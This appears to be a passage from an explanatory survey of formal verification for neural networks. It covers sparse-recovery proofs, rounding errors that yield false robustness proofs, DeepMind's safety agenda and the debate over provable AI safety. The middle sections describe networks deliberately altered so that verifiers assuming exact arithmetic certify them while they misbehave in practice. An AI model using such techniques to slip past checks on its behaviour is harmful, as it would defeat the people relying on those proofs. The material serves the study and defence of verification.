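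When the bound is too loose, the program splits the problem. The researchers found that bounds were tighter when fewer patterns remained possible, so they split on the signal rather than the ReLUs. The program creates one case for each possible next non-zero position, so every split fixes at least one more of the five non-zero positions. Splitting on whether a given position is zero would be lopsided, because 211,876 patterns have a non-zero number there and 1,906,884 don't. If all five positions are fixed and the bound is still too loose, the program halves the range of one value.

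The researchers trained networks for signals of length 30, 40 and 50, and proved every condition for all of them. Proofs took from seconds to hours. Proofs for positions that should be zero took longer, presumably because far more patterns remain possible. Verification was also slower with fewer measurements and faster when the sensing matrix was trained together with the network, but the proofs also succeeded with a fixed random matrix. In a smaller test with 15 numbers, four of the nine measurements recorded only whether a value was above a threshold, and the verifier again proved that the network found the right positions.

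The network's advantage is speed. One verified network for signals of length 50 took 0.27 milliseconds per signal on a GPU, whereas traditional solvers take seconds, according to the paper. A new sensing matrix or signal length requires new training and a new proof, so training and verifying a network makes sense only for someone who solves the same problem many times.

The paper also compares the network with basis pursuit, a standard method that picks, from all signals matching the measurements, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With 30 numbers and 15 measurements, the network was provably correct, while a solver found a valid signal that basis pursuit gets wrong. (The paper gives the size of the error as a difference in measurements, but basis pursuit matches those exactly, so it presumably means a difference between the signals.)

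This comparison favours the network because basis pursuit doesn't use the facts that exactly five numbers are non-zero and that each of these is at least 0.5. The researchers acknowledge the second point and suggest that an expert could design a better baseline. But they argue that each new variant would need such an expert, whereas their method mainly needs new training data. Only 142,506 patterns exist at this size. A simple program that tried them all would take longer than the network but would always find the right one, since the network's proof implies that the measurements determine the pattern.

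### How far "no caveats" goes

Bunel and colleagues write that a verified network of this kind solves its task with "no caveats". That is accurate for the task as they define it, because no valid signal leads to a wrong set of positions. But the definition includes several assumptions about the world:

- The measurements are exact. A ReLU network is continuous, so some small amount of noise must be harmless, but the two conditions don't specify how much.
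- The number of non-zero values is known in advance, and none of them is negative or too small.
- The sensing matrix is the one used in the proof.

The three-number example shows what can happen when an assumption fails. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0.7, the measurements are (0.7, 0.7), and a provably correct network will output an answer in which only x₃ is non-zero, with no sign that the answer is wrong.

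Finding the positions is also not quite enough to recover the signal. The final equations have a single solution only if the relevant columns of the sensing matrix are independent, which the two conditions don't guarantee. For instance, if one column were all zeros, the network might still identify that position correctly, but the measurements would contain no information about the signal's value there. Independence is easy to check separately.

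Sparse recovery allows a full specification because the signal to be recovered determines the measurements, so the correct output is known for every valid input. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that for most prediction tasks it is hard even to define the correct response to every input.

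## How far to rely on a proof, and its place at DeepMind

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Single precision, a common number format for networks, keeps about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its steps. For example, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision, because 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. Reordering the sum as (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

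Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a network's scores, but they can change the result of checking a property that has a tiny margin. The minimum of y in the two-ReLU network is −4, so the property y > −4.0000001 is true. Single precision cannot represent −4.0000001 and rounds it to −4. A program that checks the property in this format therefore tests y > −4, which fails at (2, 2), where y is exactly −4.

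Rounding affects both the verifier's own calculations and the running network, as Murray points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

### Wrong answers from verifiers

The 2020 branch-and-bound paper records wrong answers from several programs. One of its data sets, TwinStream, consists of artificial networks with two identical halves that receive the same input. The last layer subtracts one half's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so the output always equals that constant and the property "the output is positive" is true for every network. Reluplex reported several of these properties as false, and Bunel and colleagues counted those properties as unsolved.

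On the vehicle-collision data, the Gurobi baseline's invalid counterexamples all concerned properties that really are false, so its verdicts were right even though the inputs were not. (An appendix says instead that this baseline solved the whole data set, which conflicts with the paper's other results.)

Some mixed-integer programs also returned invalid counterexamples on this data, and here the paper gives a cause. These programs represent each ReLU with a switch δ, which is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and require that

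output ≤ u × δ,

where u is an upper bound on the output. Solvers typically accept a number very close to 0 as 0. If u is 10,000 and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001, a unit that should be off can output 0.1. The programs that failed stopped as soon as they found a solution with a value of zero, and the large constants meant that some of these solutions were not real. A version that kept minimizing until the output was negative solved the whole data set.

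All of these errors were false alarms or bad counterexamples, which are easier to catch than a false proof. Murray credits Jia and Rinard with finding the first false robustness proofs caused by rounding when the network runs. They found them in 2021 by searching for images almost exactly ε away from a change of label.

### Proofs about the network that actually runs

Correct bounds for the exact network may not hold for the deployed one. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and two colleagues call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds cover every output the deployed network can produce. This condition is demanding because the order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and can vary between runs.

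The researchers built networks that behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify nearly everything in others. None of the verifiers they tested detected the problem in every case. They offer no remedy, but say one is possible if the deployed network always performs the same operations in the same order. A verifier that follows that order, with the same precision and rounding, can then give sound bounds.

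These failures required someone to tamper with the network. Murray's experiments give a better idea of the risk for networks trained in the ordinary way. He tested a small verifier that other researchers had themselves proved correct and that calculates in exact fractions. It relies on a constant L that limits how fast the lead of the top score can shrink as the input moves. The label can't change within distance ε if, for every other label,

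lead over that label > L × ε.

For example, if the lead is 2 and L is 5, moving the image a distance of 0.3 can reduce the lead by at most 1.5. (Distance here means straight-line distance between images, not the largest change in any pixel.)

Murray searched for counterexamples on three networks running in single precision, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images:

- At extremely small radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, he found false proofs for all three.
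- At the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, he found none for the test images.
- He then altered the networks so that large numbers cancel exactly on paper but leave rounding errors in practice. At the standard radii, the search now refuted 24 of 9,549 proofs for MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of that network's proofs.

The altered MNIST network was 98.33 per cent accurate, compared with 98.40 for the original. The verifier could not distinguish the two because it assumed exact arithmetic, in which they are nearly the same function. So rounding seems to be a minor concern for an ordinarily trained network in single precision, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. Rounding also matters more in lower precision. When Murray ran the three original networks in a 16-bit format, false proofs appeared at radii thousands of times larger than before.

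His remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and require the lead to cover that as well. This lowered verified accuracy only from 95.40 to 95.17 per cent on MNIST, but from 35.95 to 16.96 per cent on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a more precise run of the network brought the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 27.52 per cent. The method could prove nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it doesn't yet cover calculations specific to particular hardware. Murray had a computer check the theory, but the program he ran is a separate Python implementation that has not been formally verified.

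Most other tools do not account for rounding error. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, among those that assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. Requiring a lower bound well above zero would be a partial precaution, since rounding is less likely to invalidate a proof with a large margin.

Another approach is to verify the network's code, because a property that holds for a mathematical formula can fail when code computes it. For example, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU, always increases with x. In single precision, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

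General-purpose software verifiers can reason about such details, but they are not ready for whole networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 problems, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the problems, a wrong one on 3 per cent and none on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

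### The system around the network

Even a proof about the running code covers only the network's inputs and outputs. In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera takes pictures, a network finds obstacles in them, and a controller applies the brakes. The property that matters is that the car keeps a safe distance from everything around it. Proving this requires a mathematical model of the car and its software, and another of the environment, which includes the road, the weather, other drivers and the person at the wheel.

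The environment is the harder of the two to model. If the model leaves out cyclists, the proof doesn't cover them. But a crash is always possible in a model where other cars can do anything, so no proof of safety can succeed. Assigning probabilities to what other drivers do can help, but the probabilities come from limited data and may be wrong. Cameras are also difficult to model, because they capture only part of the scene and add noise.

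The property is easier to state for the whole car than for the network. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but "stay at least two metres away" is precise once the model includes positions. Engineers can then work backward from that requirement to find how accurate the network must be.

Engineers can also list the assumptions behind a proof and monitor them while the system runs. For example, a car could slow down when fog creates camera conditions that the proof doesn't cover. However, some broken assumptions can't be detected from the data. In the three-number compressed-sensing example, a valid and an invalid signal can give identical measurements, so a monitor that uses only the measurements couldn't distinguish them.

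### DeepMind's early safety agenda

In 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining what a system should do, robustness means keeping it working under unusual or hostile conditions, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it in use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories. Most of Bunel's verification papers concern robustness, but every proof also depends on specification, because there must be a precise property to prove.

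The following March, DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group described its work in the post *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), which lists Bunel among the group's collaborators. The post presents formal verification as one of three approaches, alongside adversarial testing and robust training.

Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make a system fail. Kohli and colleagues report that it found failures within minutes that random testing would have taken days to find, or missed entirely. For example, some agents that matched people on average at navigating 3D mazes failed completely on very simple ones. But a weak search can miss failures. Many image classifiers that seemed robust against weak attacks had nearly zero accuracy against stronger ones.

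Robust training includes the interval-bound method described earlier. Of testing, robust training and verification, only verification can rule out failures, but the group acknowledged that existing methods did not easily scale to modern systems. Testing can still find faults in networks too large to verify.

Kohli and colleagues also write that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. They suggest that future systems could start from a partial specification and learn the rest from people's feedback. This would make it possible to verify more properties, but a proof based on a learned specification would be only as good as what the system had learned.

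Pushmeet Kohli, who led the group and co-wrote the main branch-and-bound papers with Bunel, was asked in an interview whether formal verification would be possible for the systems people want to use (*Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Wiblin and Harris, 2019). He said the more pertinent question was whether people could specify what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify".

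He explained that training examples are only a partial specification. Checking that a network gives the right answers on them is trivial, and checking that small changes to an input don't change the answer is harder but feasible. Beyond that, verification depends on whether anyone can describe the desired behaviour mathematically, which is possible when a network is meant to follow a known equation but not when it is meant to recognise a cat.

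He expected this problem to grow as AI became more general. A system built for one domain needs only a limited language for stating what it should do, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could in principle work on any problem, would need a language that covers all of them.

Kohli was more optimistic about the computational difficulty. No program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers have good tools that settle the question in many practical cases. Verifying small neural networks has similarly proved feasible in many practical cases, despite the NP-completeness result.

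He also warned against assuming that nobody will find a known defect, since an attacker or ordinary use will eventually expose it. The tampered networks above show why this warning applies to verifiers too.

### Verification in DeepMind's recent work

DeepMind became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, and its recent safety plans for its most capable models emphasise methods other than formal verification. The abstract of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which its researchers published in April 2025, proposes robust training and "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to judge an AI system's work. It adds monitoring and access control in case a model still has harmful aims, and lists interpretability, uncertainty estimation and safer design patterns as supporting techniques. It does not mention formal verification.

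Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company handles severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Version 3.1, published in April, defines levels of capability at which a model could pose such a risk without further safeguards. The company evaluates how close a model is to each level. If a model reaches one, the company applies measures such as safety training, monitoring and protection against theft of the weights.

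It then uses threat modelling, empirical testing and other information to judge the effect of safeguards on the deployed model. For the most serious levels, it also uses a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework's account of this process does not mention formal verification, and it includes the caveat that assessments will often be partly subjective.

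The most recent example is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). Its safeguards chapter has main headings for model training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, AI control and trusted access, but none for formal verification.

None of this shows that the company has rejected verification. A proof would be hard to fit into such a process because nobody has formally defined "helps to build a biological weapon" and the models are far too large for current verifiers.

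Formal proofs have a different role in verified code generation, for which Google DeepMind recruited in 2026. The aim is for an AI system to write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Because the proof is about the program rather than the weights of the network that wrote it, the network's size doesn't matter. Users don't have to trust the network either, as long as they trust the proof checker and the specification is right.

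Bunel's publications since 2024 include work on SynthID-Image as well as verification. SynthID-Image adds an invisible mark to AI-generated images so that a detector can identify them.

### The dispute over provable safety

Researchers disagree about whether proofs could ever make advanced AI safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification within the model. The best argument for this is that a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests can't cover every situation a highly capable system will meet. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that nobody can model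 people or biology accurately enough for the guarantee to hold in the real world. The proposal already partly addresses this objection. Its guarantees hold only relative to the world model, and that model can be deliberately cautious, allowing more outcomes than could really happen, much as a relaxation does for a network. But as the emergency-braking example shows, a model that allows too much makes every proof fail. The disagreement is therefore about whether, for a particular danger, anyone can build a model broad enough to include what really happens and narrow enough for a proof to succeed.
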